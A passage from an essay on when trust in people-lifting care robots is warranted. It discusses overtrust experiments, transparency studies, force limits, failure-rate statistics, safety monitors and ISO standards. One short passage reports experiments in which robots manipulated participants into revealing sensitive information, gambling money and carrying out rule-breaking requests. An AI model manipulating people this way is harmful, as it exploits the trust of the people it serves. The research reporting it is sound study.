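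He proposes that the amount of opacity people should tolerate depends on how useful and how risky it is, but he offers no formula for weighing the two. Someone who plays chess against a robot may enjoy thinking that it has a cunning plan. The woman risks a broken hip, so his proposal allows her robot much less opacity. The right amount also depends on the person. An engineer looking for a fault, for example, has no use for the robot's considerate remarks.

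This seems to conflict with Mazzola and colleagues, who want a robot's expressions and movements to help people infer its internal states. But they also warn that a robot's body can mislead people if its designers are careless. The two positions are largely compatible if robots only make statements that listeners can check. The woman can check "Lifting now, left side first" within a second, and after a week she knows whether such announcements are reliable. "I stopped because you looked uncomfortable" is a claim about causes inside the machine, which neither she nor Ruth can ever check.

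### Grounds outside the system

People can inspect much of a robot. A technician can open the arm and look at a bearing, and an engineer can read the code that handles the stop button. Where inspection works, it is often the quickest way to find a fault. But inspection mostly fails for the learned controller, and for almost everyone in the bedroom, so in those cases the grounds for trust have to come from outside the system.

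Outside evidence carries more weight than a robot's explanation of itself because it is more likely to differ if the robot is worse. A fluent robot would explain itself just as well with a defective controller as with a sound one, but the defect would eventually make it drop a dummy it was holding. Some outside evidence comes from the people and organisations around the machine, and *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) concludes that this whole setting should be made trustworthy, not just the machine.

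Such evidence would still be necessary even if the software were completely transparent. An engineer could follow every step of the program and find no mistake in it without knowing how a tired person shifts her weight when the robot's cold arm touches her back. Whether the lift succeeds depends as much on how she moves as on the program.

### Which cases the reliability refers to

The most serious difficulty for reliabilists is that a robot's success rate varies with the class of cases, so it has no single reliability. Suppose the manufacturer's records cover 10,000 lifts, of which 10 failed, a success rate of 99.9%. In 200 of those lifts the person was wrapped in a blanket, and 8 of these failed. The success rate is therefore 96% for people in blankets and about 99.98% for everyone else.

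On a cold morning the woman is wrapped in a blanket, so the figure of 99.9% is no use to her. But 96% may not be right either. Her blanket is wool, and perhaps all eight failures involved slippery polyester. If she narrows the class to people of her weight, in wool, on a bed like hers, she might find a dozen lifts and no failures, which is too few to establish anything. (How many lifts it takes to support a given claim is a matter of statistics.)

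Durán defines reliability over an appropriate range of cases, and this example shows how much depends on the word "appropriate". The contract helps, because it names the user, the task, the room and the weight limit, but nobody who wrote it thought of blankets. Somebody has to know which differences affect the robot's performance, and a record of successes and failures will show this only after enough failures.

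Warranted trust doesn't require full transparency, but a rough and tested idea of what the controller responds to makes evidence from its behavior much more useful. For example, an engineer who has reason to think that the controller finds people by the edges of their bedding knows to test it on people without bedding, and on bedding without people, before anyone falls. The engineer doesn't need to trace ten billion multiplications to do this.

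### When conditions change

Reliability is also often limited to particular settings. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, though reporters later found many of IBM's claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local doctors' judgement. A lifting robot that did well in Dutch care homes could have similar trouble in a small upstairs bedroom with a sloping floor.

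Durán accepts that indicators are provisional. He says that if an algorithm keeps failing, its propensity has shifted and it has become unreliable. This is a reasonable way to learn in science, where other researchers can catch the errors. But by the time a lifting robot has failed repeatedly, several people have fallen, so waiting for failures is not an acceptable way to notice that conditions have changed.

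The evidence therefore has to come with a record of the conditions it was gathered under, including the software version, the age of the arms, the range of people's weights and the kind of room. When one of these changes, the old evidence still counts for something, but how much depends on whether the change affects anything the controller responds to. New curtains probably matter less than a new blanket, but that is a guess for a robot that hesitates when the curtains are open, so someone should try a few lifts with a dummy before it lifts the woman.

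## Experiments and surveys on why people trust robots

Researchers can run the causal test for warranted trust on volunteers by changing how well a robot performs and seeing whether people treat it differently. People's trust also changes when researchers alter things that don't affect the robot's performance, such as whether it apologises.

### Following a robot through smoke

Paul Robinette, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in an office building and reported it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Volunteers, who had not been told what the study was about, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened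 the door saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in by also had exit signs.

In an experiment described in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher steered a robot that led 26 volunteers to a conference room. The robot guided half of them well and half badly, sometimes taking them into the wrong room and twice round in a circle before reaching the conference room. All 26 followed it in the emergency that came afterwards.

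When the team changed the robot's performance, people's behaviour stayed the same, so by the causal test their trust looks unwarranted. Schneier comments in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* that people's notions of trust depend on all sorts of cues unrelated to actual trustworthiness.

The result of 26 out of 26 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 13 of those people saw the robot guide badly. Even if one person in ten would refuse to follow the robot after that, there would be about a one-in-four chance that all 13 followed it. A yes-or-no choice to follow can also hide a change in trust, since someone who had become much less sure of the robot might still prefer its advice to walking into smoke.

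The team then ran smaller trials with worse robots. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the volunteers it had broken down. In another, it pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave by the door they had come in through. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that, of 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions, and three left by the marked exit. Since the first 26 all followed it, the five who didn't must have been among the 16 people in the smaller trials. If the robot's behaviour made no difference, the chance of all five being in that group would be about one in 200. So people did behave differently once the robot was bad enough. The researchers say the only way they found to stop people following it was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself.

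The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several explanations the researchers considered for why volunteers followed the robot. The volunteers may have known they were in no real danger. Most were students, who may trust technology more readily than other people. They may have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought they had to to finish the experiment. The researchers also suggested that in the rush of an emergency the robot became an authority figure.

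Wagner, one of the team, reports in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that volunteers gave the emergency low scores for realism, which provides some support for the first explanation. He also reports that few of them noticed the exit sign because they were concentrating on the robot, so most were not choosing the robot's advice over the sign.

Following the robot may not have been a mistake. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, quotes a definition from *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018): a person overtrusts when she misunderstands a risk because she underestimates the possible loss, the chance that the robot will make a mistake, or both. To show overtrust, an experimenter has to know how likely the robot is to make a mistake. This robot had no error rate of its own, because a person was steering it. It also pointed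 the first 26 volunteers to a real exit. Wagner notes that people usually leave a burning building by the door they came in through, and that many die where crowds jam together, as in the Station nightclub fire of 2003, which killed 100. A good guide robot might therefore send people to the back exit, as this one did. The dark room is the clear case of overtrust, but judging by Wagner's figures, only six people seem to have faced it.

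### Guides on a screen

People in a computer simulation were much quicker to give up on a robot that performed badly. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two experiments in which 106 and 129 people, recruited online, looked for the exit of a virtual maze under time pressure. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. One robot could reach the exit in 30 seconds, another wandered and took 90, and a third stopped in a corner with no exit.

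Poor performance by the robot cut reported trust by 53%. Whether people said they trusted the robot matched whether they chose to use it fairly well, with a correlation of 0.745 (1 would be a perfect match).

Trust followed performance in the maze, but the researchers had chosen failures that people would recognise. In pilot studies, they tried a robot that searched everywhere except the place where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another robot kept colliding with a wall near the exit, and participants didn't understand that it had failed. The researchers left both robots out of the experiment, so their 53% describes how people respond to obvious failures. A lifting robot with a worn bearing is more like the one that kept searching, because it still appears to be working and its user has no reason to suspect a fault.

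Nobody knows exactly why people abandoned a bad guide on a screen but followed one through smoke. Wagner thinks virtual tests may miss the visceral side of these situations. The online participants also had to say whether they wanted a robot, while the volunteers in the building opened a door and found one already pointing the way. The woman's situation resembles both, since the robot is physically there, as it was in the building, but she can say no to it each morning, as the online participants could.

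Wagner and his colleagues also tested whether a robot could win back trust after leading people on a roundabout route in a simulated evacuation. The robot apologised, promised to be a better guide next time, or said that it had had trouble seeing the room but had fixed its camera. Wagner concludes that apologies and promises did repair trust and that their timing mattered. In one comparison, 23% of people trusted the robot when the message came early and 70% when it came late, just before they had to decide. An actual camera repair would be a good reason to trust the robot more, but the timing of an apology isn't evidence about the robot.

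In a meta-analysis cited by Robinette and colleagues, Hancock and colleagues pooled results from 11 articles. Robot performance was the factor most strongly associated with trust, with a correlation of 0.34. Differences in performance therefore went with roughly 12% of the variation in trust (0.34 squared). That is not much for a factor that ought to determine trust, but the figure also depends on the robots studied. If they were nearly all equally good, performance would explain little of the variation even if everyone judged them perfectly.

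### Odd requests from a faulty robot

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, tested 40 people in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. In the scenario, each participant was visiting a friend for lunch, but the friend was out and had left a robot to receive them. The robot worked properly for some participants, while for others it carried out instructions incorrectly and sometimes set off in the wrong direction. The robot then asked participants to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to find a recipe, and log in with a password it supplied.

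People who met the faulty robot rated it as less trustworthy, but they were just as willing to do what it asked. Questionnaires alone and observation alone would have led experimenters to opposite conclusions about whether trust followed performance. Sanneman (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, recommends using both a trust scale and a measure of behaviour.

The two measures may have disagreed because doing what the robot asked wasn't a sign of trust. The letters and the plant belonged to somebody else, so people who obeyed risked little of their own. When Salem and colleagues asked people to explain their decisions, 26 of the 40 gave answers that the researchers classed as "autopilot", meaning they had just followed instructions. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and six expressed regret. Some thought of the robot as an extension of the researcher. Others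 brought up Stanley Milgram, the psychologist whose volunteers obeyed an experimenter's orders to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. If these people trusted anyone, it was the university, and that trust was warranted because no real friend lost any letters.

Another experiment avoided this problem because the people in it didn't know they were taking part. Wagner describes how Booth and colleagues had a robot ask students to let it through a secure door, soon after the students had received a security warning. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 students said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway.

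These students weren't obeying an experimenter, and many of them had thought of the danger, so the result is better evidence of misplaced trust than the orange juice study. But it doesn't show that they trusted the robot because it was a robot. Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, mention a study in which people unlocked a dormitory for a talking robot that seemed to be delivering food. Students might well do the same for a human courier.

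Aroyo and colleagues describe two further experiments in which robots manipulated people. In one, a robot got participants to reveal sensitive personal information and to gamble money. In the other, a very human-like robot got people to carry out morally questionable requests that broke rules they already knew. These experiments show that a robot's suggestions can influence people, but not how reliable people thought the robot was at anything.

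### Explanations and results

Other researchers have kept the robot's task the same and varied how well people can understand the robot. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, showed 322 people pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. They varied how well the robot explained itself and how legible and predictable its behaviour was, setting each to low or high. Participants then rated the robot on a 20-item questionnaire that separates trust in a robot's performance from moral trust.

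Better explanations and greater legibility raised both trust in the robot's performance and moral trust. Greater predictability raised trust in performance but had no significant effect on moral trust. None of the three strengthened or weakened the effect of the others.

In a second experiment, 901 people watched a video of a real robot whose behaviour was either easy or hard to understand. The easy version raised performance trust by 0.73 standard deviations and moral trust by 0.38. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the clearer behaviour would report more performance trust about 70% of the time and more moral trust about 61% of the time.

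The rise in performance trust could be partly reasonable, because a robot that makes its intentions clear is easier to live with. The rise in moral trust is harder to justify, because the clearer robot was heading for its charger like the other one, and nothing in the video made it more honest or caring.

Participants answered in English, German or Italian. Those who answered in Italian reported about 1.2 standard deviations more moral trust than the other two groups, three times the effect of making the robot clearer. Perhaps Italians trust robots more, or perhaps the questions mean something slightly different in translation. Either way, the same robot can get very different scores, so we can't tell from a score alone whether someone trusts a robot too much.

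The questionnaire that Angelopoulos and colleagues built to measure transparency has a similar limit. It asks people whether they feel confident predicting the robot's next moves, but doesn't test their predictions. A person can feel confident and be wrong, so a direct test would be more useful to anyone deciding whether Ruth can safely stand beside the bed.

Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, compared the effects of an explanation and of reaching the goal. Their 82 participants, mostly university students, followed a four-legged robot through a virtual landscape to collect supplies that a helicopter was due to drop. In a training run the robot crossed a river by the bridge, as planned, but in the mission it suddenly left the planned route. For half the participants it gave spoken updates, including that it had found a faster route because the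 river had dried up. For the others it said nothing. At the end, a message told participants either that the shortcut had got them there two minutes early or that quicksand had blocked their way and the mission had failed.

The researchers measured trust four times during the mission, on a scale from 1 to 7. Just after the robot changed course, people who had heard the explanation trusted it 1.2 points more than people who hadn't. By the end this gap had shrunk to 0.8, while the gap between success and failure was 1.6. The explanation raised people's trust to begin with, but failure then lowered it by about as much as it did for people who hadn't heard the explanation.

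Kox and colleagues treat the steadier trust as a benefit of transparency, but the ratings taken just before the result suggest a problem. Among people who had heard the explanation, those whose shortcut was about to succeed and those whose shortcut was about to fail trusted the robot about equally. The robot had told both groups the same thing, so they had little basis for trusting it differently. The explanation raised their trust without helping them tell a good shortcut from a bad one, so it lifted the earlier curve *T*(*w*) but gave it no slope. The result of the mission did distinguish the two shortcuts, but people learned it too late to avoid the quicksand.

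The two groups also differed in whether the robot spoke, so hearing a voice may have raised trust. But in the training run people trusted the talking robot no more than the silent one, which suggests that the explanation raised trust, not the voice. The table shows which kinds of trust changed in the two studies.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Effect on reported trust |
|---|---|---|
| Angelopoulos and colleagues, pictures | Explainability | Performance trust and moral trust rose |
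| | Legibility | Performance trust and moral trust rose |
| | Predictability | Performance trust rose, with no significant change in moral trust |
| Same researchers, videos | All three together | Performance trust rose by 0.73 standard deviations, moral trust by 0.38 |
| Kox and colleagues | Explanation of the new route | Belief in the robot's ability and integrity was higher, but belief in its benevolence was not |
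| | Success or failure of the mission | Belief in its ability and integrity was higher after success |

Success also seemed to raise people's belief in the robot's benevolence, which the questionnaire measured with statements such as "I believe that the robot would act in my best interest". But the people who later heard of a success had already rated the robot as more benevolent before it changed course. The mission's result can't have caused that earlier difference, so at least some of the gap between the groups was due to chance.

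Sanneman argues that explanations should aim to match people's trust to what the robot can do, rather than to raise it. In her example, a factory robot tells its human colleague that it can lift parts weighing up to 10 kg but can't sense whether anybody is in its workspace. A good explanation like this should make people trust the robot less in one respect, so that they keep out of its way. An experiment could test this by giving people explanations of a good robot and a poor one and checking whether the gap between their trust in the two widened. A rise in average trust wouldn't show whether people's trust had become better matched to what the robots can do.

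### Cues and abilities

People usually draw conclusions about a robot from its shape, voice and manner rather than from an explanation. Malle and colleagues argue that much misplaced trust comes from this habit. A person who gives a friendly greeting can probably hold a conversation, but a robot may say "Hi, how are you?" without being able to understand the reply. A robot may also be able to tutor a child but not notice that the child is choking on a toy. People find it hard to imagine such isolated abilities because, in humans, harder skills build on easier ones.

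The woman could make the same mistake with her robot. Because it tells her "Lifting now, left side first", she may assume that it would understand a cry of pain. The contract requires it to halt when somebody says "stop" or presses the red button, but not when somebody cries out. A robot that runs a language model might understand her cry without that affecting how hard its arms grip.

Malle and colleagues report that a robot's arms, fingers and torso lead people to credit it with abilities such as perceiving and learning, while facial features, skin and clothing suggest feelings and a sense of right and wrong. Giving a lifting robot a kind face is therefore likely to lead people to trust it in ways its performance can't justify. Masotti's point about emotional displays applies to these features too.

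It isn't easy to correct these impressions. Manufacturers can describe a robot's limits in the manual, but Malle and colleagues expect that people won't read it. In one study they cite, children who had been shown a robot's mechanical side treated it as socially as children who hadn't. Malle and colleagues think a robot can do better by failing visibly at something beyond its abilities, or by saying outright that it can't do it. For a robot that lifts people in the bedroom, a plain statement is the better choice, because failing while holding someone could hurt them.

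Most of this evidence comes from brief encounters, but expectations also matter when people wear a robot. Wagner and two colleagues surveyed parents of children with mobility disorders about exoskeletons, motorised frames that support the wearer's limbs. The children's average age was nine. Wagner reports that 55% of the parents expected their child to climb, jump or run in the device, and that 62% would typically trust the child to handle risky situations. He presents this as overtrust, which may be right, but the survey alone can't establish it because the answer depends on what the devices can withstand.

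Surveys of the general public are even less informative. Even among the 901 people who watched the robot video, most reported little experience with robots. When asked whether they trust robots, such people have to imagine the robot, the task and the danger. Their answers may help a company forecast sales, but they don't show whether a particular robot should be trusted to lift someone.

### Staged danger and obedient volunteers

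These experiments are a good way to find out what influences trust. If researchers assign people at random to a robot that apologises or one that doesn't, and the first group trusts it more, the apology is the likely cause. But researchers struggle to expose volunteers to the kind of risk that makes trust matter. Salem and colleagues point out that an ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment with real danger. Researchers also can't tell volunteers that a robot is unsafe and hard to control, because that would cause too much stress. Even if an experiment did involve some danger, volunteers might feel safe because they knew an established university had approved it.

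This makes it hard to tell which way the results are biased. People who know that the smoke is harmless may follow a bad robot more readily than they would in a fire, because a wrong turn won't hurt them. Or they may follow it less readily, because they are calm enough to look for an exit sign. Kox and colleagues' participants had to stay close to the robot throughout, so their ratings show what they thought of it, but not whether they would have kept following it if they could have turned back.

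Novelty causes another problem. Some of Salem and colleagues' participants said they were so absorbed in the experience that they would have done anything the robot asked. That feeling would probably fade after a few weeks of being lifted out of bed by a robot. People might then get a better sense of what the robot does well, or they might stop thinking about it at all. An hour-long experiment can't show which would happen. Salem and colleagues want long-term studies in people's homes, and ask what would happen to trust if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one mistake with severe consequences.

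The robots were also simpler than the ones people may soon live with. A researcher steered the evacuation robot, and Kox and colleagues' robot followed a fixed script. A robot with a learned controller might fail in ways its user doesn't recognise as failures, and the maze pilot studies suggest people can follow such a robot for a long time.

Researchers could get around some of these problems by using tasks where failure is real but does little harm. For example, the woman's robot could carry her laundry basket every day for two months. Before each trip, she would estimate how likely it was to arrive without spilling anything. Partway through, the experimenters would secretly make the robot clumsier. If her estimates fell as the spills increased, her trust in the robot as a laundry carrier would have passed the test. It would still be unclear how much her experience with the basket should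 affect her trust in the lifts.

The experimenters would also need to know how often the robot actually spills the basket before and after the change. Otherwise, they could see her trust fall but couldn't tell whether it had fallen far enough. They can measure the spill rate by running the robot many times without asking for anyone's opinion. For the lifts, they would have to run similar tests with a dummy.

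## Safety tests, formal proofs and safety cases

Engineers can learn a lot about a lifting robot before it lifts anybody by pressing its arms against a force sensor, having it lift a dummy thousands of times, and proving that parts of its software always stay within a limit. Each method relies on assumptions about the person and the room, and its results are of little use where those assumptions are false.

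### How hard an arm may press

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a specification that limits the force and pressure that factory robots working beside people may apply to each region of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the limits to earlier German recommendations and a University of Mainz study, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when each person first felt pain. The limits are at least twice as high for a knock lasting less than half a second, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

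Pagliarani and colleagues turn a limit of this kind into a margin. If *F* is the force of the contact and *A* the largest force allowed for that person and situation, the margin is

1 − *F*/*A*.

A positive margin means that the contact stays within the limit, and a negative one means that it goes over. Suppose the robot's arm knocks Ruth's forearm with 90 newtons, roughly the weight of a 9 kg suitcase, and the limit is 150. The margin is 1 − 90/150 = 0.4, so the knock used 60% of the allowed force. (These figures are invented.)

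If engineers measured the 90 newtons in that very situation, the 0.4 is sound as far as the force goes. Often they have only predicted it from a model of the collision. In the usual model, which Zanella and colleagues reconstruct, the robot is a mass *M* moving at speed *v*, the body part is a mass *m* at rest, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness *k*. When the spring is fully compressed, both masses are moving at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is *Mv*/(*M* + *m*). Subtracting their kinetic energy at that moment from the robot's original kinetic energy leaves

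½*rv*², where *r* = *Mm*/(*M* + *m*).

That energy has gone into the spring, which stores *F*²/2*k* when it pushes back with force *F*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the peak force:

*F* = *v*√(*kr*).

Suppose the robot's arm acts like a mass of 20 kg and Ruth's forearm like one of 2 kg, the figure in the specification. Then *r* is about 1.8 kg. If the same knock comes while her forearm is resting against the bed rail, the forearm can't move away, so in the model *m* becomes infinite and *r* rises to 20 kg, 11 times as much. The force goes up by a factor of √11, to about 300 newtons, and the margin falls from 0.4 to about −1. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, and an engineer who assumed her forearm was free to move would have reported a margin of 0.4 in good faith.

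Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification uses the same masses whether or not a person has room to recoil. They recommend calculating for the trapped case wherever someone might get trapped. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments with sharp-edged objects in which the impact speeds that caused serious skin injuries were 5 to 20 times higher when the body was free to move than when it was trapped. The woman has a mattress under her and may have a wall beside her, so the trapped case is the normal one for her.

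The other numbers in the model can be wrong too. The specification estimates the robot's mass as half of its moving parts plus whatever it carries, but the mass a person feels depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. If the estimate is too low, the calculated speed limit will be too high. The force a person can tolerate also depends on the shape of the contact. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports thresholds at the shoulder muscle of about 272 newtons for a cylinder and 168 for a wedge, so a bracelet caught between the padded arm and the woman's wrist might matter more than the padding.

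### Whose pain set the limits

The force a robot is allowed to exert on a person is uncertain. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, note that most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were preliminary because they came from unverified figures in the literature. The team tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body, squeezing with one machine and striking with a pendulum, and increased the load until it began to hurt. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense up before a blow. Men and women had different thresholds in some regions. The team's doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there might damage vital nerves, so the study gives no pain threshold for it.

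*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact* reports that volunteers began to feel pain at forces below the specification's limits but could bear forces above them. Part of the difficulty is choosing a representative figure. The paper uses the third quartile, the force at or below which three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain. A robot that stays within such a limit may still hurt most of the people it touches, though it is unlikely to injure healthy people.

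Pain is a useful warning for healthy volunteers because it usually comes well before injury. Behrens and colleagues confirmed this on arms and legs before moving on to more delicate parts of the body. The same may not be true of a woman in her seventies with thin skin and brittle bones, or of someone with little feeling in her feet.

Pagliarani and colleagues propose that a robot should act on a pessimistic estimate of its margin. Before each movement, its software would calculate a lower bound on the margin, chosen so that the real margin falls below it in at most a fraction α of validation trials. The robot would move only if the bound was positive, and would otherwise switch to a prepared fallback. For example, if the predicted margin was 0.4 but the lower bound was −0.1, the robot would use the fallback.

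If α is 5%, one movement in twenty may turn out worse than the bound. If the bound was only just above zero, some of those movements will break the limit. A designer can set α to one in a thousand instead, but checking whether the robot achieves that rate takes thousands of trials.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose an engineer has the robot move a dummy from bed to armchair *n* times without a harmful failure. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

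(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the robot fails in fewer than 1 transfer in 1,000, the woman's threshold. If one trial fails, he needs about 4,740 in all, because the chance of seeing at most one failure drops to 5% when the expected number of failures is about 4.74. With two failures, he needs about 6,300.

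The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 transfers would pass the test only one time in twenty, not that the robot has a 95% chance of being good enough. This holds only if the engineer fixes the length of the test beforehand and reports every run. If the engineer restarts the test after each failure without repairing anything, the same robot has a better than even chance of a clean run within 14 attempts.

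Robots that meet the requirement can also fail the test. A robot that fails once in 2,000 transfers, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance. The test is therefore worth running only if the robot is far more reliable than the manufacturer claims.

At two minutes a transfer, 3,000 trials take 100 hours on a test rig. In the woman's bedroom, at two lifts a day, they would take more than four years. Stricter limits soon become impractical to test even on the rig. If she accepts a 1 in 100 chance of a serious fall each year, the robot may drop her at most about once in 73,000 lifts. Showing that takes about 219,000 trials without a drop. The rig would have to run day and night for ten months, and by then wear would have changed the arms substantially.

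What counts as a failure also needs deciding in advance. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, separate whether a robot completed its task from whether it did so safely. Suppose that in 1,000 transfers the robot does this:

| | Within every safety limit | Over a safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the armchair | 960 | 12 |
| Did not reach it | 25 | 3 |

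The robot could truthfully be advertised as completing 97.2% of its transfers, but only 96% were both complete and safe. The engineer should count 15 harmful failures rather than 3, because 12 of the completed transfers were harmful. The other 25 failures harmed nobody, but each would have left the woman in bed.

### When old trials stop counting

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and trials on a test rig are rarely independent. Suppose the engineer used 30 different blankets for 100 transfers each, and that a bad blanket makes the robot fail often enough to show up within 100 transfers. For finding bad blankets, he has run 30 trials rather than 3,000, so by the same rule up to one blanket in ten could still be bad. If he used only one robot, he has learned almost nothing about how often the factory builds a defective robot.

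A software update weakens the inference because the trials tested the old version. If the manufacturer repeats 300 transfers after the update and all go well, those transfers alone show only a failure rate below 1 in 100, so the claim of 1 in 1,000 still depends on the earlier trials. The earlier trials remain good evidence after an update to the robot's voice, if engineers can show that the voice has no connection to the arms, but they are much weaker evidence after engineers retrain the controller.

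Engineers can feed the old camera images and load readings into the new controller and compare its commands with the old ones. This catches large changes with little effort. But once the new controller moved an arm differently, it would receive different images that aren't in the recordings.

The same problem arises when the room or the user changes. Trials on a level floor did not test the robot on a sloping one, and a limp 60 kg dummy is a poor substitute for a 115 kg man whose leg goes into spasm. Yang and colleagues want engineers to identify which claims each change affects, then run a few targeted tests if the change is minor and a fresh evaluation if it is major. They add that better average performance is not enough to justify releasing an update. The bedroom robot could improve on average while becoming worse at handling people who grip the bedpost.

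Simulation can run hundreds of thousands of transfers overnight, with every mattress and lighting condition the engineers can think of. This makes it good for finding failures, but it is weaker proof of a low failure rate because every transfer happens under simulated physics, and a mattress that looks realistic may not sink as a real one does. Yang and colleagues therefore want teams to check a simulator's contacts, delays and human behaviour against physical results.

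### Proving that a limit holds

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case that a model of it allows. For example, the program that handles the robot's stop command might have a few dozen states, such as "arms rising" or "holding", and a checking tool can follow every possible sequence of events through them. If the tool shows that pressing the stop button always leads to "holding" within half a second, the proof covers every case in the model, which no number of tests could do. The proof still depends on the button's wire being sound and the brakes working as specified.

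Nobody can do the same for the whole learned controller, because it has too many possible inputs and nobody can write down exactly what a good lift is for every person. Engineers can instead put a monitor between the controller and the motors, a small program that is simple enough to check and blocks any command that would break a limit. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes this as the practical arrangement for robots with learned skills, with fixed limits on speed and force and zones the robot may not enter. The survey also mentions a training method that cut a measure of safety violations by 83.6%. That still leaves about a sixth, whereas a sound monitor enforces its limit whatever the controller has learned.

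Thumm and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for robot arms, called SARA shield. In each control cycle it works as follows:

1. The controller proposes a movement, which may be unsafe.
2. The shield adds a braking manoeuvre to the end of the next small step of that movement.
3. It calculates every position that each part of the robot, and each part of the person's body, could occupy before the robot has stopped.
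4. If the two regions overlap, it works out whether the robot could trap the person or only push them, and compares the robot's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part and type of contact.
5. If the energy is low enough, the robot takes the step. If not, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest, which is safe, and takes each step only after checking that it can stop afterwards. It therefore always has a safe option, whatever action the controller proposes.

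Thumm and colleagues prove that the robot's energy at contact stays below limits for pain and injury. The proof assumes that sensors locate the person with a known maximum error and delay, and that no part of the body moves faster than a set speed, for instance 1.6 metres per second. If the delay and braking together take a quarter of a second, the shield allows for a hand travelling 40 cm. If the grandson runs in at 3 metres per second, he covers 75 cm in that time, and the proof no longer applies to him. The energy limits come from pain and injury studies, which have the weaknesses described above.

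The researchers located people with a motion-tracking system. In the bedroom the robot would probably rely on cameras, and the woman is under a blanket. If another neural network estimates where her arms are, the shield's guarantee depends on a component that nobody has verified.

The design also needs to change for a robot that holds people. SARA shield's safe state is a stationary robot, but the bedroom contract requires the arms to keep holding the woman after a stop and then lower her. Engineers would have to prove that the robot can do this from every point in the lift. Limiting the arms' energy also doesn't stop her from sliding off them. Engineers have to anticipate each such danger and write a rule for it, in this case perhaps that the arms may not rise until both detect her weight.

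A monitor can also interfere badly. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a filter that acts only at the limit may intervene abruptly, or may have no safe movement left if the controller keeps proposing unsafe ones. An abrupt halt is unpleasant when the robot is carrying a box and worse when it is carrying a person. Making the limits stricter does not solve this because, as Zanella and colleagues note, a robot could meet the safety standards by staying switched off.

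### What the standards ask for

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO (2025) reissued in February 2025. Its first part is for robot manufacturers, and its second is for companies that install robots for a particular job. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 one. The committee dropped the term "collaborative robot" and now refers only to collaborative applications, since safety depends on the whole job. For example, an arm that can safely hand someone a sponge may be dangerous when it hands them a knife.

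Where contact is possible, the installer must now measure forces and pressures, which the 2011 edition did not require. Zanella and colleagues report that the limits are carried over unchanged from ISO/TS 15066. The instruction handbook must state the limits, contact areas and effective masses, along with the response time of each safety function. Manufacturers and installers must also assess the threat from hackers. These requirements give an outside engineer specific figures to check.

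For heavier or faster robots, safety functions such as the emergency stop must reach "performance level d". A related standard, ISO 13849-1, defines this as fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A million hours is 114 years, too long to test, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of components and from how far one part can cover for another. The figure measures how likely the stop function is to work when someone presses the button, but not whether the learned controller will choose a good grip.

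Meeting a standard doesn't guarantee that a contact is harmless. Thumm and colleagues, working from the 2024 final draft, criticise a rule that treats any contact as safe if the robot moves slower than 0.25 metres per second. They argue that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed, and that the rule suits only blunt shapes.

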